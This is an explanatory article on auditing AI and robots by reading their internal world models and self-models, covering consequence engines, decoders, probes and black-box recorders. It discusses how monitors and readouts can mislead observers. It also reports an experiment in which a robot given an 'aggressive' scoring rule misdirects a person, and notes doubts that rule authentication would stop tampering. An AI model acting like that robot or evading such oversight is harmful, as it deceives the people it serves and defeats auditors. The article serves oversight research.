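# Auditing an AI by Watching Its Internal Model of Itself and the World

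## What is an AI's internal simulated world, and what does it mean to audit it?

Some machines choose actions by predicting their consequences. They do this with a world model, an internal model that estimates the state of the surroundings and predicts how they will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. A self-model is the part of a machine's internal model that represents the machine's own body, abilities, condition or likely behaviour. A warehouse robot that predicts where a box will land has a world model. If it also predicts that its own arm is too short to reach the box, it has a self-model as well.

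An AI's models of itself and the world exist as numbers in a computer, so an outsider can in principle copy and inspect them while the machine runs. Engineers routinely do this when debugging robots. It is harder to say whether such inspection can support a judgement that an autonomous machine is working properly. That depends on what kind of model the machine has, how the model's numbers are translated into a picture or a sentence, and how the machine uses those numbers.

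### From Craik's small-scale model to a robot with a double

The idea predates artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. To predict something, a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world. A bridge designer represents steel as numbers, calculates with them, and translates the results back into steel, which costs less than running trains over a series of trial bridges. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of "its own possible actions" can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise.

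Craik added that a model need not look like the thing it models. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that uses pulleys and levers to add oscillations of different frequencies, so that their sum rises and falls with the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it shares what Craik called a relation-structure with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter for the prediction. He also held that any working model must break down somewhere, because it either has properties that the original lacks or lacks properties that the original has. Anyone who inspects an internal model may therefore not recognise what it represents, and the model will certainly be wrong in some respect.

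Craik left open how the model should represent the organism's own actions. Owen Holland, a roboticist at the University of Essex, addressed this in *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2004). He considered a hypothetical robot on a complex mission in changing, partly unknown and hostile surroundings, and concluded that it would probably need separate but interacting models of its body and of the world. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) develops this into a design in which each possible action is an interaction between a model of the agent and a model of reality.

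The result was CRONOS, a human-sized robot with artificial bones, tendons and muscles, and SIMNOS, a physics simulation of the same robot in a simulated room. At the launch, CORDIS's *Scientists aim to develop conscious robot* reported that computers would analyse and show what went on in the robot's "brain" while the team looked for signs of consciousness. Gamez (2008), who worked on the project, describes the intended loop in *Progress in machine consciousness*. Software would use the video from CRONOS's eye to work out where things were and how the robot had moved, and would update SIMNOS to match. SIMNOS would then simulate candidate actions before CRONOS carried out the selected one. Each such simulation is a rollout, which means one run of the internal model forward in time to predict the future for a chosen course of action.

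Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008), in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, got the loop working for a narrow task, knocking down an object on a table. CRONOS has 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its parts can move) and elastic muscles, which make it very hard to control. The system tried possible actions in SIMNOS, rendered the simulated body and table as images, and evaluated those images with the robot's own sensory system. Once an action worked in simulation, the real robot performed it. Marques and Holland (2009), in *Architectures for functional imagination*, define such a mechanism as one that lets an agent simulate its own actions and their sensory consequences and benefit behaviourally from doing so, which excludes simulations that have no effect on behaviour.

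This arrangement is unusually easy to observe, because the controller scored the rendered images and a person looking at the same images would see what the choice depended on. However, the project did not get much further before it formally ended in 2007. Holland told Evans-Pughe (2009), in *I think, therefore…*, that most of the time had gone into infrastructure, and that the team could let the system run freely only about a year after the project ended.

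### Earlier attempts to show a robot's inner states

The people who first put robots' inner states on a screen mostly wanted to understand consciousness, not to audit the robots. Because language cannot specify everything about how a scene looks to someone, Chrisley and Parthemore proposed in *Synthetic Phenomenology* to use depictions that a perceiving and acting robot would help to generate. They define synthetic phenomenology as the use of an artificial agent's states, interactions and capacities to specify the contents of conscious experience. The experience belongs to a hypothetical organism that the robot models, and the robot itself need not have any. Gamez uses the term more broadly, for finding out whether an artificial system can have conscious states and describing them if it does.

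Igor Aleksander of Imperial College London built neural networks whose states "depict" the world and the organism in it. *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (Aleksander, 2007) reports that implementations display these depictions on computer screens to make the machine's state explicit. A depictive state resembles what it stands for, so the observer avoids the difficulty that Kelvin's pulleys would pose. Aleksander's *Reverse Engineering the Mind* contrasts such a state with a program that stores Florida as the symbol "FL". The same article shows a model visual system in which each dot on the screen is the firing of one simulated neuron and the dots together form a face. The system also checks where most of its activity is and comments on whether it is seeing or imagining. This is an early and very simple self-report, meaning a machine's answer to a question about its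 own state or behaviour. These demonstrations were small, and *Axiomatic Consciousness Theory For Visual Phenomenology In Artificial Intelligence* (Aleksander and Morton, 2007) describes its extension of the method to larger scenes as a feasibility study, apart from one toy simulation.

Work with the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, came closer to what an auditor would want because it produced both a picture of the robot's internal model and separate evidence that the model worked. In one experiment that Gamez reviews, Holland and Rodney Goodman let a simulated Khepera follow walls and avoid obstacles while an algorithm grouped its sensor readings and movements into a few recurring combinations. Plotting the stored movements step by step, together with the range-finder data, produced the map that the robot had in effect been storing. They then found that the stored model could steer the robot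 accurately and detect anomalies.

In another, less reassuring Khepera experiment from the same review, Tom Ziemke and colleagues "blindfolded" a simulated robot by replacing its sensor input with its own predictions of that input. The robot behaved much as before, but its pattern of activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input) was very different. An observer who had learned what normal activity looked like in the sighted robot would have seen something strange, even though the robot's driving had changed little.

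People disagreed about whether any of this could capture consciousness. A blogger at Conscious Entities objected that people also picture themselves picturing themselves, and asked how that would appear in a model. Holland replied in the comments that he was interested in the situation of the self-model, which was "something we can examine using our technology". An auditor can use the technique without settling the dispute, because a map drawn from a robot's stored data shows that data whether or not the robot feels anything.

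### Four kinds of machine

How a machine got its internal model determines what an auditor can see in it. In a robot with an explicit simulator, such as CRONOS, people wrote the program that represents the robot and its surroundings. *The Computer After Me* (2014) describes using this kind of embedded simulation to test what-if questions and choose among possible next actions, and Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" is a later example. Cicerobot, a museum guide in Agrigento that Gamez also describes, sends a copy of its motor commands to a 3D simulator, which predicts the next camera image. The robot compares that image with the real one and uses the differences to correct the simulator. Programmers chose the variables in these systems, so they know what each number represents.

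Other robots learn a model of their own body. Hoffmann (2010) surveyed robots that build, extend or adapt such a model, which roboticists call a body schema. More recently, researchers at Columbia Engineering placed a robotic arm in a ring of five video cameras and let it move freely for about three hours while a neural network learned how motor commands affected the arm's position. The arm then used this self-model, which was accurate to about 1% of its workspace, to plan movements and avoid obstacles, and it detected and compensated for damage to its body. "You can't just peek into a neural network," the laboratory's director, Hod Lipson, says in Neuroscience News' *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself*. The team struggled with various visualisation techniques before the self-model appeared as a flickering cloud that surrounded the arm and followed it as it moved.

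An agent with a learned world model also learns about its surroundings, often from images and a record of its own actions. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Given the current state s and an action a, it assigns a probability to each combination of next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r, where the reward is a score for how well the task is going. The state is usually a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the model's current estimate of the situation. An encoder computes this state from the agent's observations and actions so far. In an influential system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the encoder compressed each 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with a new action produces a rollout, which can be any length, but small errors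 compound and a long rollout can drift from reality.

Nobody assigned meanings to those 32 numbers. Researchers can use a decoder to turn latent states back into images and look at imagined futures, but the agent may not need a decoder itself. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a world model that never reconstructs observations, so it produces no images to inspect. The self-model in such an agent may also be hard to locate, since it may be only what the network has learned about the effects of its own actions.

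A language-model agent is a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may have no single simulated world to display. Zidan and colleagues judge that language models generally lack a persistent representation of the state of the world, but this is a sweeping generalisation, and researchers dispute how far these models form partial models of the world and of themselves. Still, a standard agent has no component that does what SIMNOS did. Its information about its situation is spread across the text it has read and written, any files it keeps, and its activations. An observer can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. The observer can also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action, or ask it for a self-report,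 though the reliability of self-reports is in question. Each method gives only partial information, and the results may not fit together into one coherent account.

### Monitors, audits and two meanings of "outside"

A readout turns internal state into something an observer can use, such as a picture, a label, a score or a sentence. SIMNOS's rendered images, Lipson's cloud and a probe's labels are all readouts. A monitor is a person or system that watches a machine while it runs and can raise an alarm. An audit is an examination meant to support a justified judgement about whether a machine is working as intended. Monitoring can supply evidence for an audit, but an auditor may also want tests, design documents and maintenance records. A monitor that detects one fault very well may not support any general judgement about the machine. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from outside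 evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

"Outside" can mean outside the machine or outside the company that runs it. For example, a control-room operator at a firm that runs delivery robots on city pavements is outside the machine and sees only its readouts. But the operator's colleagues wrote the software, and they can extract any internal variable or alter a robot for a test. A city inspector is outside the company too, and sees only what the firm chooses to share or is legally required to share. A program on the robot that checks the route planner is outside the planner but inside both the robot and the firm. A demonstration that the firm's engineers can read the robot's model does not show that the inspector can. Even full access would help the inspector little if nobody knew what the variables meant.

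### Three questions about a map on a screen

Suppose the control-room screen shows a map with one robot as a dot on the pavement, two metres from the kerb. The operator is inclined to believe the map, but could be wrong to do so in three ways.

The map on the screen may show the robot's estimate incorrectly. For example, the software might hold two possible positions at nearly equal odds, one on the pavement and one in the road, while the screen shows only the likelier one. Readout fidelity is how well the readout matches the internal state it is meant to show. Checking it requires comparing the screen with the numbers inside the robot, which is easy if a programmer labelled them and hard if a neural network learned them.

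The planner may ignore the estimate. Suppose the robot steers by a cruder routine that keeps a fixed distance from the nearest wall. The map is correct and the robot stays on the pavement, but the map plays no part in the steering, so an auditor reading it would get no warning that the steering could fail on a street without walls. Causal use is whether the displayed state drives what the machine does, and an engineer can test it by changing the state and watching the behaviour. For example, the engineer could shift the stored position of the kerb by a metre. If that shift would force a planner relying on the kerb to change course, but the robot doesn't, then the map isn't driving the steering, at least for that decision. Watching alone would not reveal this, because the map and the path agree in ordinary conditions.

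The estimate may also be wrong. If the wheels slip on ice and the software counts their turns as forward motion, the robot can end up in traffic while the screen correctly shows the software's estimate that it is on the pavement. Accuracy is how well the internal state matches the real world and the robot itself. The self-model therefore matters too, since a robot whose software does not register a worn brake will predict the wrong stopping distance even with a perfect map. Checking accuracy requires evidence independent of the estimate, such as footage from a street camera. Cicerobot partly checks accuracy by comparing expected and actual images, but a faulty camera would make this check unreliable.

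The difficulty of each question depends on the machine. The design of the CRONOS experiment largely settled fidelity and causal use, leaving accuracy, where Craik expected every model to fail. For a language-model agent, all three questions are open, and an observer can judge accuracy only after finding an internal state definite enough to compare with the world.

From the control room, a display error can look the same as an estimation error. If the screen shows the robot on the pavement when it is in the road, the display may have drawn the position wrongly or the software may have estimated it wrongly, and the two faults need different repairs. The errors can also cancel out. If the software places the robot a metre too far left and the display shifts everything a metre to the right, the screen will match the street, but the planner will still steer by the wrong position.

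## What does an observer learn from a robot that carries a simulator of itself?

A robot with a hand-written simulator is the easiest self-modelling machine to watch because its variables need no decoding. One well-documented design is the consequence engine, which Winfield proposed in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014).

### One cycle of the consequence engine

An object tracker supplies the positions of the robot and everything near it, and the speed and direction of anything moving. The engine copies this situation into a simulator that contains models of the robot and its surroundings. The simulated robot runs the same control program as the real one, so it should react to a wall or a person in the same way. The simulator runs the candidate actions one at a time, each from the same starting situation and for a fixed length of simulated time, and stores where everything ended up and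 whether anything collided. An evaluator applies rules to the stored outcomes and, once it has all of them, passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks the one that best suits the task. The robot can drive without this machinery, which runs alongside the controller and overrides it when necessary.

Winfield's worked example is a robot with a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It has four possible next actions, and the simulator might produce these results:

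| Action | Distance moved | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Collides with the wall |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision |

The evaluator passes "ahead right" and "stand still" to the controller, which takes "ahead right" because that almost certainly brings the robot closer to its destination. Someone watching from outside would see only a robot turning right, but someone who also had the table would know why it did not go straight on, and that it would have stopped if the way to the right had been unsafe too.

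### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine on small wheeled robots in a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. The robot with the engine was supposed to travel from one end to the other while staying at least 22 cm away from five other robots. Those five wandered with only short-range obstacle avoidance, to represent pedestrians looking at their phones.

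About twice a second, the engine gave each candidate action a base value, which was higher for positions nearer the goal, and simulated what would happen. If another robot came within 22 cm in the simulation, the engine subtracted a penalty, typically a hundred times the largest base value. For example, if the largest base value is 10, an unsafe action worth 10 drops to −990, and a safe sidestep worth 2 ranks above it. The robot carried out the action with the highest value.

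For comparison, the same robot also drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The team ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times purely in simulation. The main measure was the danger ratio, the percentage of the run during which another robot was inside the safety radius. Winfield's 2018 summary on Robohub, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, reports that the engine cut the mean danger ratio from about 20% to zero. The paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that safety was almost perfect in simulation and greatly improved with real robots. With the engine, the robot took about 50% more time and covered about 30% more distance. The engine ran an average of 8 to 10 simulations per time step.

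The conditions were favourable. A motion-capture system on the ceiling supplied nearly exact positions, and the simulated robots ran the same code as the real ones, so the simulation closely matched reality. A robot among real pedestrians would have neither advantage.

The experiment also shows what a good display might look like. In the animation accompanying the Robohub summary, yellow lines show where the engine predicts nearby robots will go, and a light blue projection shows which of 34 candidate actions it has chosen. A viewer can continually make a rough check of the engine's accuracy by comparing each yellow line with the path the robot then takes. But the engine leaves out robots beyond a certain distance to save computing time, so a missing yellow line means that the engine has ignored a robot, not that it has predicted the robot is harmless. The animation also omits the futures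 that the engine rejected. At 8 to 10 simulations per step and about two steps a second, drawing every simulated future would mean showing about 16 to 20 a second, probably too many for a person to follow.

### A simulated harm is not a plan

Showing the rejected futures without explanation would be worse than leaving them out, which makes the display easier to read. In the wall-and-hole example, two of the four rollouts end badly. Someone who saw only the simulator's output would see the robot crash into a wall and fall into a hole, moments before the real robot drove safely past both. The engine simulates bad outcomes so that it can reject them. An alarm triggered by every simulated crash would therefore go off during normal operation. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) suggests regarding the sequences that a robot simulates but never carries out as "constructed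 fictions", and the ones it carries out as historical narratives.

An observer can't simply disregard harmful rollouts either, because sometimes the robot carries one out. Winfield's 2014 chapter has a second example, in which a person is walking towards a hole and the engine rates the danger to each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
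|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

The robot looks after itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here that is "ahead right", so the robot deliberately bumps into her at low speed to keep her out of the hole. An observer who saw only the chosen rollout would see a robot about to hit a person, and would need the other three rows to see that it was a rescue. So to interpret a simulated harm, an observer needs the alternatives, their scores and the final choice.

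The robot may change even its final choice. In another experiment that Winfield describes, two robots standing in for people headed for danger at the same time, and the rescuing robot had no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then turned to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the engine re-evaluating its options about once a second. A display of the robot's current choice would have been correct at every moment, but an observer could not have relied on it to predict where the robot would be a few seconds later.

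### The same simulator with a different score

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much depends on the scoring. They used two humanoid robots, one playing a person and the other her assistant. Only the assistant knew which of two buttons on the floor was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. For each of these five actions, its simulator predicted where both robots would end up.

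The assistant then scored each predicted position by its distance d from the incorrect button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With distances in metres, someone who ends up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and someone who ends up a metre away scores more than 0.99. The program computed one score for the person and one for the assistant, and a single line combined them into a total. The researchers tried three versions of that line:

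| Total score | If the person heads for the correct button | If the person heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|
| The person's score (ethical) | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| The assistant's own score (competitive) | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Minus the person's score (aggressive) | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

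Given the same starting positions, all three versions simulate the same five futures, so an auditor who studied only the simulations could not tell the helpful assistant from the malicious one. A single choice might not be enough either, since the ethical version picks "do nothing" when the person is right and the aggressive version picks it when she is wrong. To tell them apart, the auditor has to read the scoring rule or see enough choices in different situations.

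Programmers can check the rule more rigorously when they have written it explicitly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built an executable model of an ethical consequence engine and used model checking, which searches through a program's possible states to check whether a stated property holds. They verified that the engine selects actions that keep people out of harm's way when it can. The result applies to a model of the engine and takes the ethical priorities as given. An auditor would still have to confirm that the robot actually runs the verified rule, and Vanderelst and Winfield are pessimistic about this. They considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server and shutting down any robot that failed, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker.

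### What people understand when they watch

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested whether ordinary people can make sense of such information, using a small tracked robot that searched a pen for humans. The robot followed a reactive plan and had no simulator. The plan ranked six drives, including "emergency avoid", "detect human" and "sleep", and each drive took over when its conditions were met and no higher-ranked drive was active. A screen displayed the plan and highlighted the parts in use at each moment.

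In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot online, about half of them with the plan display alongside. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, with the display on for some and off for others. Everyone then answered questions in their own words about what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know who had seen the display scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

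| | Without display | With display | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 |
| Real robot | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |

The display improved scores a lot in both settings, but people who had it still got little more than half the marks. Some participants with science or engineering degrees decided that the robot was building a 3D map or looking for certain colours. The display may also have made people more confident. Among those who watched the real robot, 89% with the display said they understood its objective, compared with 50% without it.

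Speech seems to work about as well as a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its decisions aloud and found a comparable gain in understanding. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of household tasks such as setting a table, participants rated a robot system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its planned steps than when they could not see the plan (p = 0.026). Some used the list of steps to find where the plan had departed from what they meant to ask for, which is closer to auditing. However, a transparency rating measures how well people feel they understand a system, and they may be wrong.

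These experiments measured whether people could follow what a robot was doing. They did not test whether people could spot a malfunction, which is harder because they would also have to know what the robot should have been doing.

A robot with a simulator could in principle also answer questions. Winfield's 2018 paper proposes that a care robot asked "why did you just do that?" should rerun its latest decision in the simulator and explain the result in words, such as "I turned left to avoid bumping into someone." If asked "what would you do if I fell down?", it could simulate the fall and describe the action it would choose. This was a thought experiment, but an auditor could compare each of the robot's answers with the simulation behind it.

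### Robots that learn the shape of their own body

A robot can also learn its self-model instead of getting it from programmers. Winfield counts a four-legged, starfish-like robot, described by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006, among the forerunners of his engine. The robot had to work out how its own parts were connected. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted, and software generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the readings. The software then looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, because its result would be the most informative, and the robot performed that movement. After 16 such cycles, the robot used the best candidate to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait.

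Each candidate was an explicit simulation, so the researchers could draw it and see whether it was right. The robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. It could not check whether its answer was correct, but errors tended to be larger in runs where the candidates disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.425). An observer who could see all the candidates would therefore have had a rough indication of how far to trust the best one, which they could not get from seeing the best one alone.

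Later self-models are neural networks, and researchers have to do more work to make them visible. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* how they did this for the Columbia arm whose self-model appeared as a flickering cloud. Their network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and returns the distance from that point to the surface of the robot's body. To draw the body, software queries many points and joins up those where the distance is zero, which takes about 2.4 seconds. To plan a movement, it queries points on an obstacle's surface and predicts a collision if the distances add up to nearly zero.

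The picture and the collision check come from the same network, so the picture is a fairly direct view of something that drives the robot's behaviour. It is also fairly accurate. In 100 simulated tasks, the planner found 95 paths that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. But the picture does not show where the robot predicts the tip of its arm will be. A small additional network makes that prediction, and the planner relied mainly on it to touch a target with the tip. The picture could therefore look right while the estimate of the tip was wrong.

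The damage tests show why the self-model's picture needs to be compared with the real robot. When the team unplugged a motor so that one joint stayed at 90 degrees, the self-model still produced an arm with a working joint. Software detected the fault by comparing the model's arm with the real one, as seen by depth cameras. It then searched for the joint angles that best explained what the cameras recorded and found that one joint was always near 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When the team instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, which pointed to a change of shape. The method assumes that only one of these two things has happened.

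In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera to build a robot's self-model. They overlaid the predicted body in green on the camera's image of the real arm, so a viewer could compare the two. After they swapped in a bent part, the green shape no longer matched the arm, but it matched again after the model was retrained on new images. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a self-model that also reproduces the robot's surface texture. The researchers gave each of its eight learned segments a different colour, so a viewer can see how the model has divided up the arm.

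Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a good fit to images is not enough to show that a model has the robot's movements right. Their model represents the position and direction of each joint's axis as explicit measurements, which an engineer can check directly. On a real six-jointed arm, half of its predictions of the tip's position were within 6.4 mm of the true position. For a standard model that had been calibrated to the arm, the equivalent figure was 11.7 mm.

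An observer also needs to know whose body the model describes. Earlier systems assumed that the robot knew which body in the camera image was its own. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that identifies itself among several bodies by finding the one that moves when it issues a command, and then builds its self-model from that body. If it picks the wrong one, an observer could be looking at a detailed and accurate model of a different robot.

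### Keeping a record for investigators

A robot may hurt someone when nobody is watching. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the component that judges actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot made an incorrect decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions for investigating accidents and near misses.

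How much such a record explains depends on what the designers count as a control decision. Suppose the robot in the example above bumps into the person and she complains. A log of only "ahead right" and the motor commands would look like evidence of a fault. A log with all four simulated outcomes, their scores and the scoring rule would show that the engine had predicted a fatal fall. It still wouldn't prove that there was a hole, since the tracker might have been wrong. To check that, the investigator would need the raw sensor data or a witness. Even a full log may therefore not show "exactly why" the robot acted, but it would at least let the investigator distinguish a bad score from a bad simulation.

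The engineering body IEEE has a broader transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard defines five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each group of people with an interest in a system. Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, certifiers need to scrutinise its processes, and accident investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to a malfunction. Designers and operators can use the levels to assess and improve a system during development. A robot with a clear screen and spoken explanations could score well for users but badly for investigators if it discarded its simulations after every decision. Because the levels measure only transparency, a robot running Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive scoring rule could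 in principle reach a high level if its makers disclosed the rule.

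## Can an observer read a world model that the machine learned for itself?

A world model that an agent learned for itself has no labels for its variables, unlike the consequence engine. An observer can try to turn the latent state back into pictures, or train probes to find a plan in the agent's activations. The observer can also infer from the agent's choices alone what it must have learned, which would suit the city inspector, who has no access to the internals.

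### How DreamerV3 imagines a future

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a well-known agent with a learned world model. It learns tasks such as video games from images, actions and rewards. Its world model has the four parts that Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses to describe such models in general:

| Part | Takes in | Produces |
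|---|---|---|
| Memory update | Previous memory h, previous snapshot z, last action | New memory h |
| Encoder | New memory h, new image | Snapshot z of the current situation |
| Dynamics model | New memory h, but no image | Prediction of z |
| Decoder | h and z | A picture |

Together, h and z make up the latent state. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version with 64-by-64-pixel images, in which z consists of 32 variables with 16 possible values each. The dynamics model assigns a probability to each value, and the software draws one at random, so two rollouts from the same starting point can differ.

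During training, the agent acts, records what happens, and adjusts the dynamics model so that its prediction of z comes closer to what the encoder computes once the real image arrives. To produce a rollout, the software starts from a real image and then stops supplying images. The policy network chooses an action, the memory updates, the dynamics model predicts the next z, and the cycle repeats. The world model also predicts the reward at each step, and the policy learns from these predicted rewards, so it needs much less real trial and error.

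When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, its policy picks an action directly from the current latent state, without running rollouts. It therefore produces no equivalent of the consequence engine's table of rejected futures. An observer can start a rollout from the current state to see what the world model predicts, but that rollout played no part in the agent's choice. Imagined futures influenced the policy earlier, during training.

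### What the decoder draws

The decoder's picture of a latent state can leave things out, so the state may be harder to read than it looks. Yao and colleagues originally planned to include Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They ran ball-detection software on 1,992 frames predicted by DreamerV3, and it found the ball in none of them. In frames from another world model, DIAMOND, it found the ball 86.4% of the time. The ball may have been missing from DreamerV3's latent state, the decoder may have failed to draw it, or the software may have missed a faint one. The researchers did not separate these causes and replaced Breakout with another game. When a decoder is trained to reduce pixel errors, leaving out a ball that covers only a few pixels adds little to the error, even though the whole game depends on the ball.

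Some information cannot appear in a single picture. To predict how a pole on a moving cart will fall, a world model needs the pole's speed as well as its angle, but a still frame shows only the angle.

A decoder can also add details that are missing from the latent state, because it has to give every pixel some colour. Suppose the latent state contains no information about whether a crate is red or blue. The decoder will still draw a crate, probably in the colour most common in training or in a blend of red and blue, and nothing in the picture will show that the colour is a guess.

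A decoded picture is more informative when the machine itself relies on it. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned world model to a robot arm that already has a control network for turning camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. The system generates several candidate movements, predicts the latent states that each would lead to, and decodes these into images. A separate network scores how far each sequence of images advances the task, and the robot performs the highest-scoring movement. With unfamiliar objects, this raised the success rate from 23.75% to 66.25%.

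Someone watching the decoded images would see what the choice depended on, as with CRONOS. But the images were only moderately accurate for this purpose. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between scores for imagined clips and scores for real clips of the same movements, so the imagined scores accounted for a little under half of the variation in the real ones. The error in the latent states also grew as the rollouts got longer.

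### Finding a plan with probes

Some agents have no separate world model to decode. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the environment. Its network has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

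The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The answer in each case is up, down, left, right or never. They trained a simple probe to predict each answer from only the 32 numbers for that square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had computed much of the answer itself.

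When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some games the agent began with a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

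They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which the player could push one box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. Each probe has 32 weights for each answer, and adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers should shift the agent towards representing that square as one it won't use. The researchers did this along the short route and added the weights for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

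| Layer edited | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

### Why changing the state is better evidence than reading it

The probes alone show that the agent's activations contain information about its future moves, but not that this information helps produce them. A probe would do equally well if one part of the network correctly forecast the agent's moves while another part chose them without using the forecast, just as the control-room map can match the path of a robot that steers by the nearest wall.

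Editing the forecast tests whether the agent acts on it. If it does, the edit should change the actions in the particular way the researchers specified in advance, and otherwise the actions should stay the same. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which both the decoded plan and the behaviour switched to the long route.

The random edits matter because any disturbance might make the agent leave its usual path. In most of these tests, random edits produced the long route about 30% of the time, but the rate varied widely between sets of random weights. The result for box routes in the first layer, 56.2% against 31.5%, is therefore only moderate evidence, while the result in the third layer, 80.6% against 4.1%, is much stronger.

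Even a successful intervention has limits as evidence. The researchers showed that editing these numbers at every step to block the short route can redirect the agent, in levels designed to offer two routes. Such edits can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. And the researchers had to guess what the agent might represent before they could train a probe for it. The layout of the board helped them, because the network kept a separate set of numbers for each square. Researchers also use probes on language models, but the activations of those models have no comparable layout.

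### Recovering a model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an outsider can sometimes recover a world model without seeing any activations. In the theorem, a world model is a set of transition probabilities, each written P, which give the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It can be given goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times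 the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.2, for example, succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent would.

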